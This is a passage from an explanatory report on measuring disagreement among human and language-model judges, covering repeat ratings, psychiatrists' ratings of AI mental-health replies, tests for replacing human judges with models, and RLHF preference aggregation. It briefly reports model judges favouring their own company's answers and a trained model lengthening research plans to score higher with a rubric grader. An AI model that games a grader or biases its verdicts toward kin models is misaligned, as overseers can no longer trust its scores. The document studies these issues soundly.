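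Strictness moves all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect correlations, which leaves 0.85 of the variance. Two judges have only the items in common, so their scores correlate at 0.30/0.85, or 0.35, in both panels. When one judge rates the same pages twice, the judge's stable pattern is also the same both times, so in the first panel the two sets of scores correlate at (0.30 + 0.35)/0.85, or 0.76.

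Judges account for 0.70 of the variance in the first panel. The stable part of this (level plus stable pattern) is 0.50, so about 71% of the disagreement would recur if everyone rated the pages again. In the second panel, only 29% would.

If each judge rated every page many times and averaged the results, the differences between occasions would disappear. Two judges' averages would then correlate at 0.30/0.65, or 0.46, in the first panel and at 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, in the second. The judges in the first panel have different views, while those in the second largely share a view but apply it inconsistently. Adding judges would raise the reliability of the average score equally in both panels, because the Spearman–Brown formula uses only the correlation between judges, but the first panel's average would still mix different views.

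### What repeat ratings have found

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 82 people answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in a changing order to make them harder to recognise.

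On the three controversial pairs, the group's answers split 53 to 47, 63 to 37 and 72 to 28. But individuals gave their own more frequent answer 86% to 88% of the time on average. Someone answering at random would score slightly above 50%. These figures imply that two answers from the same person matched about 80% to 83% of the time, and two answers from different people 50% to 60% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore came from people who held different views and kept to them. These choices resemble the worth question on the trial's form more than most medical ratings do, because they require people to weigh things like years of life against dependants.

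People changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study in which 404 people completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a change deserves respect if it comes from reflection but not if it comes from fatigue. A repeat rating can show that Martin has changed his mind about the payroll manager, but someone has to ask him why.

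Judges can disagree consistently for reasons other than their values. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were. Agreement on similarity of meaning was low (alpha 0.33), yet individuals were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again in reverse order. Each person may have had a settled but different idea of what "similar" means. *Quantifying idiosyncratic and shared contributions to judgment* (2020) also found that people rating objects agreed with themselves but not with one another. Ratings of faces were consistent both within and between people, while ratings of complex patterns lacked both kinds of consistency.

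### Large data sets without repeats

A very large number of ratings can't replace repeat ratings. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings by 12,649 experts, who rated biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. In its most detailed model, differences in the experts' strictness accounted for 11.5% of the variance, and the papers and journals together accounted for 7%. Another 49.5% came from differences in how experts weighted a paper's attributes, which the researchers inferred from tags such as "new finding" or "good for teaching".

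The 49.5% is hard to interpret because the expert who rated a paper also chose its tags. If one expert writes "interesting hypothesis" only on papers she loves and another writes it on nearly everything, the model will give them different weights even if they value hypotheses equally. When Ward and colleagues shuffled the tags at random, the figure fell to 0.6%. This rules out the model's flexibility as the explanation, but the figure would have fallen whether experts valued different things or only used the tags differently. There were also only about 1.2 ratings per paper. Experts picked papers they thought worth recommending, so the papers probably differed less than usual.

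Grant reviewers seem to differ much less in strictness. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied reviews from four Norwegian funders. On a seven-point scale, a reviewer's score was typically 0.57 points from the average for that application. Removing all differences in strictness would shrink this gap by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the combination of reviewer and application. Neither analysis included repeat ratings of the same item by the same judge, so we can't tell from them how much of this kind of disagreement was stable.

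### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), comes closest to explaining why experts disagree about advice. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, rated every response on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

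The table gives the reliability of one psychiatrist's ratings (an ICC for absolute agreement), Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | Reliability | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
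| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a score was typically 0.60 points from the average of the three. They disagreed least about ADHD, where a score was typically 0.46 points from the average. This difference of about 0.14 points is small but probably real.

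After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and usually passed a response that wouldn't hurt anyone. B considered whether the response would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. C stressed cultural context and how little an AI knows about its users. When rating boundaries, C gave a high score only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, so 332 of the 360 responses got a 2 from C. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

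Jafari and colleagues conclude that the judges disagree about principles, and that averaging their scores produces a compromise none of the three would endorse.

### How far the psychiatrists' study supports its conclusion

Part of the case rests on the negative alpha for boundaries, which the researchers interpret as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But a constant gap in strictness can make alpha negative by itself. Suppose Martin gives four pages 2, 2, 3 and 3, and Anna gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5. They put the pages in the same order but are always two points apart, so the observed disagreement is two squared, or 4. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is about 2.86, so alpha is 1 − 4/2.86, or −0.40.

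C's average score for boundaries was well over a point lower than the other two psychiatrists' averages, which can have the same effect. The ICC is more informative here because its numerator, the average covariance between the psychiatrists' scores, would be negative if they generally ranked the responses in opposite orders. The ICC was small but clearly positive, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.12. Based on the published averages, removing the differences in strictness would raise it to very roughly 0.2 to 0.3 if the variance of a psychiatrist's scores averaged between 0.3 and 0.6, so the psychiatrists would still disagree a great deal about which responses were better.

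Some of the disagreement may also come from the rubric. It describes a 2 for boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that sends the user to a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions that it comes from an AI doesn't fit either description. C seems to have focused on the missing statement and A on the referral. A and C may well have different principles, but separate scores for the disclaimer and the referral would have shown whether they agreed on what each response contained.

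The harm scores don't fit the account of C's outlook very well. Jafari and colleagues took C's high scores to mean that C saw the most potential for harm, but in the published rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw the least. If C used the scale backwards, the scores reflect a misunderstanding rather than a clinical philosophy.

Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so we can't know whether another safety-first psychiatrist would rate as A did. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they gave their ratings, and people can construct a consistent story about inconsistent choices. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate stable patterns from inconsistency, because nobody rated the same response twice. They also acknowledge that more calibration might have helped. C's rule about disclaimers is good evidence of a stable difference on one factor. For the other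 seven, a difference of principle is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

### From disagreement to "there is no right answer"

When experts disagree this much, people often conclude that the question has no right answer. Philosophers have debated a similar argument about morality since antiquity. Applied to the payroll manager's wish to do all the caring herself, it runs:

1. Anna thinks this is a good thing to want, and Martin thinks it isn't.
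2. They would still disagree if both had all the facts, judged competently and had reflected carefully.
3. The best explanation of a disagreement that would survive all this is that there is no right answer.
4. Therefore, there is no right answer to whether her wish is a good one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls disagreement that would persist in ideal conditions "radical". The philosopher John Mackie made the best-known modern version of the argument from moral disagreement, using the variety of moral codes to argue that there are no moral facts. He didn't extend it to science, because he thought scientists disagree when their evidence is inadequate.

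One reply to the first premise is that the question may be vague. Anna may mean that the wish is admirable, while Martin may mean that it will make her unhappy. Both claims can be true, so Anna and Martin haven't yet disagreed.

Another reply is that what is good may differ from person to person. Full-time caring can give one woman's life meaning and make another ill. If Anna pictures the first woman and Martin the second, each may be right about the person they have in mind. There would then be a right answer about the payroll manager, but no general answer about daughters. The encyclopedia describes a similar argument about polygamy, in which one basic principle might support different verdicts in societies with different conditions. This reply fails if Anna and Martin both know the payroll manager well and still disagree.

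Missing information is a reason to doubt the second premise. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects, and Anna and Martin may have made different guesses about whether the father would accept a paid carer. Psychiatrist B noted that raters of the AI responses also have to imagine who will receive them, and may imagine different people.

Judges may also disagree because some are more competent than others. In the study of written arguments, experts noticed things about one problem that most novices missed, but this difference doesn't suggest that the problem had no answer. Competence is hard to establish, though, when there is no answer to check the judges' ratings against.

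Some disagreements are harder to attribute to shortcomings in the judges. The psychologists Cohen and Nisbett found that white Americans in the South were more accepting of certain kinds of violence than those in the North, and traced this to a culture of honour that settlers brought from herding societies. The philosophers Doris, Plakias and Stich argue that the difference would probably persist in ideal conditions, since neither side seems to be missing any facts. Critics reply that both sides may have failed to reflect systematically on their views. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers haven't agreed on what counts as a shortcoming in a judge, so confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical are premature.

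The third premise may be false even if the second is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* notes that disagreement alone does not challenge the view that there are moral truths. Some questions may have answers that people are poor at finding. The third premise also counts against the argument itself, because well-informed philosophers still disagree about whether the argument succeeds.

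This seems enough to show that a low alpha alone doesn't prove that the ratings are all subjective, though it doesn't show that a right answer exists. Researchers can't settle whether one does, but they can partly test the second premise by removing the ordinary causes of disagreement and measuring how much disagreement remains.

### A sequence of checks

The easiest check is to adjust for strictness by subtracting each judge's average score from all of that judge's scores, then recalculating agreement. This works only if the judges have read comparable pages, preferably assigned at random. If agreement rises sharply, the judges differ mostly in how strictly they score, as some of the psychiatrists who assessed patients' capacity did.

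Judges who sort items into categories can also disagree because they use different thresholds. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as containing stigma, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Even if all three had ranked the items identically from least to most stigmatizing, the new annotator could have agreed with the other two on at most 63% and 58% of items, respectively.

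Next, each judge should rate about 30 pages again after at least two weeks. These should include easy and difficult pages and be mixed with new ones, without the judges knowing which are repeats, because they may copy any earlier scores they remember. Thirty pages are too few to assess one judge precisely. If the correlation between a judge's two sets of ratings were 0.76, its 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.88. Pooling the results from twelve judges gives a much more precise estimate. If judges agree with themselves hardly more than they agree with each other, the remedy is clearer criteria, shorter sessions or more ratings per page, and the remaining checks can wait.

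If the judges are stable, the researcher should find out what they assumed and supply the missing facts. The payroll manager can say whether her employer refused unpaid leave and what her father thinks of paid carers. The judges then rate the page again. They should also rate some pages again without new facts, because scores may shift when people read a page a second time. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on allocating kidneys, four participants asked for more information and mentioned that it might change their initial judgment. Some facts can't be supplied, such as how long the payroll manager's father will live, and judges who guess differently may keep disagreeing for that reason alone.

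The researcher should then ask the judges for their reasons instead of guessing. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to explain why they thought one sentence did or didn't follow from another. Their explanations agreed poorly with an earlier analysis by linguists (alpha 0.30). People who chose the same answer sometimes understood the text differently, much as annotators can reach the same moral verdict for different reasons.

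Asking judges for their reasons can change their judgments. In the kidney interviews, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants matter when the interviewer asked them to explain their view. The researcher should therefore keep the original scores.

A judge's stated reason is also only a hypothesis about what caused the rating. A researcher can test it by writing two versions of a page that differ only in the feature the judge named. If Martin does object to guilt, as he says, he should give a higher score to a version in which the payroll manager wants to care for her father out of affection. The psychiatrists' study could have tested C's rule the same way, by adding a one-line disclaimer to some of the responses.

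Finally, the researcher can look for clusters of judges. Suppose twelve judges form two groups of six, and scores correlate at 0.60 within a group and 0.10 between groups. The average over all 66 pairs is 0.33, which could be mistaken for a sign that all twelve loosely share one standard. A table of every pair's correlation would reveal the two groups. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches of text annotated under the same guidelines. The variation came mainly from which annotators had worked together on a batch, not from what the texts contained.

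Clusters can also appear by chance, especially in a small panel. The researcher should look for them in half the pages and check whether the same judges group together in the other half. It also helps to record the judges' relevant views before they start. Jafari and colleagues recommend this for clinicians, and in the trial each judge could write down what they think adult children owe their parents. If those statements predict which judges join Anna's group and which join Martin's, and the groups still differ when everyone has the same facts, the researcher has good grounds for calling it a difference of values. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the difference would persist after unlimited reflection, as the second premise requires.

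## Using a language model as a judge

Most of the checks described so far require more ratings, and collecting ratings from people is slow and expensive. A language model could score all 200 pages in the job-and-parent trial within minutes, then score them again with a different rubric. Before relying on those scores, the researcher needs to know how well they match the scores people would give.

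### Setting up a model judge

A model judge is a language model given instructions that include the question, the page to rate and the rubric, which a model can also help write. The researcher has people score a sample of pages and adjusts the instructions until the model's scores are close to theirs. The researcher then compares the model's scores with people's scores on new pages, because instructions revised many times to fit one sample may fit only that sample.

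*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI-written news answers, using the expert standards described earlier. For each question, experts labelled about 200 to 300 items. The researchers found the items where the model's labels differed from the experts', had an AI coding agent suggest changes to the instructions, and repeated this until agreement levelled off. Experts then labelled a new set for the final test, and a senior expert settled disagreements among them.

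The table shows the results on the new items. All the alphas except the last were given earlier. F1 combines how often the model is right when it applies a label with how often it applies the label to items that deserve it. Here it is averaged over the labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| Question | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Model against final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.95 |
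| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| What type of source is it? | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Which way does the answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The two columns use different statistics, so the first row doesn't show that the model beat the experts. The model did worst on factual claims, where the experts also agreed least. Most of their disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, for example whether the evidence justified the words "most states".

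When a model and people disagree on a question like this, the model isn't always wrong. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the model had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the model was right or the claim was open to real doubt. The trial's researcher should therefore read the pages on which the model and the human judges differ most before concluding that the model is wrong.

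### Consistent models can still be wrong

A model can give the same text different scores, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models scored each response ten times, and at least one in five scores differed from the model's most frequent score for that response. Averaging many runs removes most of this variation, but the model may still make the same mistake in every run.

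Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, but they can share mistakes too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and had four AI models answer. An answer counted as good if it mentioned the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked for the missing facts, and as bad if it was as confident as if nothing were missing. The same four models then judged all 200 answers. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians judged 50 of the answers without seeing the models' verdicts.

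The models agreed with one another about as well as the people did (Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 for the models and 0.64 for the people). The human figure is a little misleading, because Afrasyab and one of the clinicians agreed almost completely (0.88), while the two independent clinicians agreed much less (0.47). One of these two called 52% of the answers appropriate, and the other called 70% appropriate.

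Each of the four model judges rated between 66% and 84% of the 50 answers appropriate. All four were clearly more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians, and GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the 31 answers that all four models approved.

Pooling the models' verdicts didn't solve the problem:

| Verdict | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
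|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four approve | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three approve | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four approve | 0.56 | 0.38 |

No way of pooling the models' judgments did noticeably better than Grok alone. The models' errors were mostly in the same direction, so pooling couldn't cancel them. Compared with the majority of the three people, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on one. Requiring all four models to approve probably matched the stricter clinician best because fewer answers pass that way. The study had only 50 answers, so the order of the rows could easily change in a larger one.

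The deletions were also imperfect, since by Afrasyab's own assessment 14 of the 33 different messages behind these answers could still be answered safely, or at least didn't lack anything essential. This doesn't explain the leniency, because the gap between the models and the human majority was wider on the medical questions that had lost something important (29 percentage points) than it was overall (21 points).

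### Comparing a model with a panel's average

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* appears to show a model agreeing with experts far more than they agree with each other. Sixteen practising managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated ten decisions on four criteria from 1 to 5. Two managers' ratings correlated at 0.158 on average, while the model's ratings correlated with the managers' average at 0.715.

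These figures aren't comparable. The first compares one noisy judge with another. The second compares one judge with an average of 16, in which much of the noise has cancelled out, and almost any judge would correlate better with that. If two judges correlate at r, one judge should correlate with the average of k others at

r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

If each judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the square root is the standard deviation of their average. With r = 0.158 and k = 15, it is 0.46, so a typical manager's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.34 (0.158/0.46) with the average of the other 15. The fair benchmark for the model's 0.715 is therefore 0.34.

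The model still did about twice as well as a typical manager would, so it probably picked up something that the managers had in common. But the evidence is weak. Even if all 40 scores (ten decisions on four criteria) were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.715 would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, and it is probably wider because four scores for the same decision are unlikely to be independent. The correlation was above 0.89 for how well a decision was justified and how well it respected the constraints. It was 0.70 for whether the judge agreed with the decision, which is closer to a question of values.

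The model was also much stricter than the managers, which the correlation doesn't reflect. Its scores averaged 3.53 and theirs averaged 4.58, and it came within one point of the managers' average for only 57.5% of the 40 decisions. Giving every decision a 4.5 would have done better. The scale stops at 5, so for the managers' scores to average 4.58, at least 72% of the decisions must have averaged above 3.5, which is within one point of 4.5. The model's scores may still distinguish between decisions, which identical scores can't do, but the trial's researcher couldn't use them with a cut-off that people had set.

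Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote all ten decisions, so the study can't show how well Claude would judge what people write about their own lives.

### A test for replacing a human judge

A fairer comparison sets the model against one human judge and uses the remaining judges as the standard for both. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a formal test that requires at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Suppose Anna, Martin and a third lay judge, Ruth, have scored the reasoning on the same 100 pages, and so has a model.

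1. Leave out one judge, say Martin. Anna's and Ruth's scores are now the standard.
2. On each page, see whether Martin or the model is closer to that standard. For the payroll manager, Anna gave a 6, Ruth a 5, Martin a 3 and the model a 5. Martin's typical distance from the two women (the square root of the average squared gap) is 2.5 points and the model's is 0.7, so the model wins this page.
3. Count the pages. Suppose the model is closer on 45, Martin is closer on 35, and they tie on 20. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Martin on 65% of pages, and Martin does at least as well as the model on 55%.
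4. Subtract an allowance from Martin's figure, because a model costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. Martin is a lay judge, so his 55% becomes 45%.
5. Check whether the model's lead, 65% against 45%, could easily be due to chance. With these numbers it could not (p is about 0.014), so the model beats Martin.
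6. Repeat the procedure leaving out Anna and then Ruth, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the judges, which here means two of the three.

Calderon and colleagues tried this on ten datasets with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results varied a lot between criteria. On a dataset of AI replies meant to support queer young people emotionally, every model passed when judging whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed on four of the ten criteria. The hard criteria often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the person's situation, and a judge of the payroll manager's page would need both.

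With an allowance of 20 percentage points and enough pages, a model could pass even if it was closer to the other experts on only 35% of pages and the expert was closer on 50%. That may be worth accepting when experts are scarce, but it would be wrong to report that the model was as good as an expert.

The standard also measures only how well a model agrees with the other judges. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect result if it always gives the panel's majority answer or average score. If the panel believed that Reno was east of Los Angeles, a model that correctly placed it to the west would fail.

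### Panels whose members read different pages

The original test requires all judges to have rated the same items, but in the trial each page might go to only three of the twelve judges. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of pages and three human scores for each, replaces one of the three with the model's score, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement reliably increases disagreement by no more than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06, to 0.34.

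Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Every model they tried could judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

Moral verdicts on real-life stories are closer to the trial, and agreement on them depended heavily on the choice of model. Alpha among the human judges was 0.38. Replacing one person's verdict with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.45, but using a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, lowered it to 0.08.

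The test becomes meaningless when people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, even a model that answered at random started to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. The three psychiatrists who rated AI mental-health responses would have met this condition on only one of their eight factors.

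A model can also pass with the whole panel but fail with a group within it. On a dataset about the safety of AI conversations, four models passed with the whole panel. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed with the Latinx raters. If most of the trial's judges think as Anna does about a daughter's duties, a model that always sides with them could pass without ever giving a score that Martin would accept. To use a model to judge whether a preference is worth having, the researcher would need to test it separately with each group of judges, so it would be simpler to leave that question to people.

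### When several scores are reasonable

A person rating a page may think it deserves either a 3 or a 4, but write 3 because the form allows only one number. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing people to choose a single rating can lead a researcher to pick the wrong model as a judge.

Suppose people and two models answer yes or no to whether each of 100 participants considered enough options. For 60 participants, only one answer is reasonable. For the other 40, both are, and people who have to choose one say yes. The first model gets all 60 clear cases right but says no for the other 40, so it agrees with people 60% of the time. The second gets 15 of the clear cases wrong but says yes for the other 40, so it agrees 85% of the time. If people could tick both answers, and a model's answer counted as correct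 whenever it was one of those ticked, the first model would score 100% and the second would still score 85%.

How much this matters depends on how often people would accept a second answer, which most datasets don't record. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried several assumptions on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. When they assumed that raters who hadn't called a comment toxic would have accepted that label up to 20% of the time, the usual method, agreement with the majority, picked the best of five models. When they assumed 30%, it picked a model that made the same decision as people on 55% of comments, while another did so on 84%.

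A researcher could ask people to mark every score they consider reasonable for the pages used to check a model judge. This takes little extra time and shows which disagreements are real. If Anna would accept any score from 5 to 7 and Martin would accept only a 2 or a 3, a model's score of 4 falls outside both ranges.

### When the judge and the aid are related

A model judge may favour text from its own company's models. Afrasyab found signs of this. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated its own answers overconfident 14% of the time, the second-best result of the four models. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, which moved GPT-5.5 to third place.

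GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other judges approved 70% of them, a gap of 16 percentage points. Some of this gap was general leniency, because GPT-5.5 was also about 5 points more lenient than the others towards other models' answers. That leaves about 11 points of possible favouritism towards its own. Those 11 points could still be due to chance, though the four judges taken together did favour their own company's model (p = 0.04). Each company had only one model in the study, so the judges may have been responding to a familiar style rather than to the model family itself.

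Some developers deliberately use a judge that is related to the model it grades. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the original model to grade them. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to satisfy more of the rubric and model judges tend to favour length. The researchers therefore limited the length. They also had human experts compare plans from before and after training, and the experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. The experts' preference is much better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the grader.

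In the job-and-parent trial, participants who used the aid may repeat its arguments and phrases in what they write, and a judge from the aid's model family may favour those pages. The researcher can check for this with a second model judge from another company. Suppose the judge from the aid's family scores the aided group's pages 0.6 points higher than the other group's, and the unrelated judge scores them 0.2 points higher. General leniency can't explain the difference, because it would raise both groups' scores.

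The related judge might be giving higher scores to the aid's style, or it might have detected a real improvement that the other judge missed. To find out, the researcher should have human judges score a sample of pages from both groups without telling them which participants had the aid. If the human judges also find a gap of about 0.2, the researcher should distrust the related judge. If they find no gap, both models may be giving higher scores to prose that sounds like a chatbot's.

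## Testing an AI aid when judges disagree

The judges in the job-and-parent trial may still disagree after the researcher has written a careful rubric and trained them. If they are merely inconsistent, a real effect is harder to detect. But if they have different values, the choice of judges can determine whether the aid appears to help or harm.

### Random disagreement

A tired judge scores some pages too high and others too low. If these errors are unrelated to which group a page comes from, they average out to about the same amount in both groups, so the difference between the groups' averages is still right on average. Harvey, Glinsky and Chu (2026) make this point about medical trials in *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*. Low reliability makes an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it if the errors are random and the analysis applies a linear model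 to a continuous score, as a comparison of averages does.

The second condition rules out cut-offs. Suppose the aid raises the quality of people's reasoning by 0.4 standard deviations, and the researcher counts a page as good if it scores above the unaided group's average. With perfect ratings, 50% of the unaided group and about 66% of the aided group would pass. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.27, the aided group's figure falls to about 58%, which halves the measured benefit.

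Even when the researcher compares averages, noise means that the trial needs more people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number of participants per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98

if the ratings are perfect. With a reliability of R, the variance of the scores is 1/R times as large, so the trial needs 98/R participants per group. The table uses the Spearman–Brown formula to show what happens when one judge's reliability is 0.27 and several judges read each page.

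| Judges per page | Reliability of the average | Participants per group | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 363 | 726 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 231 | 924 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 187 | 1,122 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 142 | 1,704 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 120 | 2,880 |

Using one judge per page requires the fewest ratings but 442 more participants than using six. Six judges are cheaper if recruiting a participant costs more than about two ratings, which it surely does when each participant uses an aid and writes a page. Going from six judges to twelve saves only 44 participants and adds 1,176 ratings, or about 27 for each participant saved.

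Repeated measurements of patients also show diminishing returns. In a trial for people with rheumatic diseases, described in *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size*, measuring each patient three times cut the required sample by 21%, and five times by 27%. These savings are smaller than those in the table, probably because a single measurement was already more reliable than a single judge is here.

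The job-and-parent trial has only 100 people per group. It would have about a 31% chance of detecting the effect with one judge per page, and about a 65% chance with six. If the one-judge version found no difference, that would be very weak evidence that the aid doesn't work.

### Disagreement about values

Suppose each participant either resigns (option A) or keeps the job and hires a carer (option B). Judges in Anna's camp give A a 5 and B a 1, and judges in Martin's camp do the reverse. The aid changes the decision of 20% of its users, all from B to A.

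| Panel | Average for A | Average for B | Apparent effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% Anna's camp, 40% Martin's | 3.4 | 2.6 | +0.16 |
| 50% each | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 40% Anna's camp, 60% Martin's | 2.6 | 3.4 | −0.16 |

The effect is the share of users who switch multiplied by the gap between the two options, which is 0.2 × 0.8 for the first panel. The aid does the same thing in all three rows, but it raises the average score by 0.8 under the standards of Anna's camp and lowers it by the same amount under those of Martin's.

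Recruiting more judges doesn't solve this. In the 60/40 population, two judges picked at random come from the same camp 52% of the time, and their scores correlate perfectly. The other 48% of the time, their scores are exact opposites. The average correlation is therefore 0.52 − 0.48, or 0.04, which looks like almost pure noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the researcher would need 96 judges for a reliability of 0.80. Their average would reliably measure only which camp is larger and by how much.

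With a small panel, luck also affects the result. If the population is evenly divided and the researcher recruits twelve judges at random, the panel has about a 39% chance of splitting 8 to 4 or more unevenly. The aid would then appear to raise or lower the average by at least 0.27, only because of who joined the panel.

Values also get mixed together when a developer trains an aid on people's choices between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically fit a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and then train the aid to produce replies with high fitted scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the data don't record who made each choice, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, given enough comparisons of random pairs. A reply's Borda count is the average share of people who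 prefer it to each of the others.

Borda count can favour one option even when most judges prefer another. Suppose 60% of judges rank resigning first, a paid carer second and a care home last, while 40% rank a paid carer first, a care home second and resigning last. Resigning beats each alternative 60 to 40, so its average is 60%. A paid carer gets 40% against resigning but 100% against a care home, for an average of 70%, so the trained aid would favour a paid carer. If the developer left the care home out of the comparisons, the aid would favour resigning. The majority could also make the aid favour resigning by falsely ranking a paid carer last, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

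Choices between replies also don't record how strongly each person prefers one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention it less. In an invented example, 80% of customers score the grant information 4 and other content 5, while 20% score them 7 and 1. The grant information has the higher average, 4.6 against 4.2, but it loses 80% of the comparisons.

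### Mistakes in the design

A trial can also produce a false result if different judges read each group's pages. Two of the three psychiatrists who rated AI responses gave average scores for boundaries that were 1.69 points apart. If the more lenient one had read only the aided group's pages and the stricter one only the other group's, a useless aid would have appeared to raise scores by that much. Each judge should therefore read equal numbers of pages from both groups, in random order.

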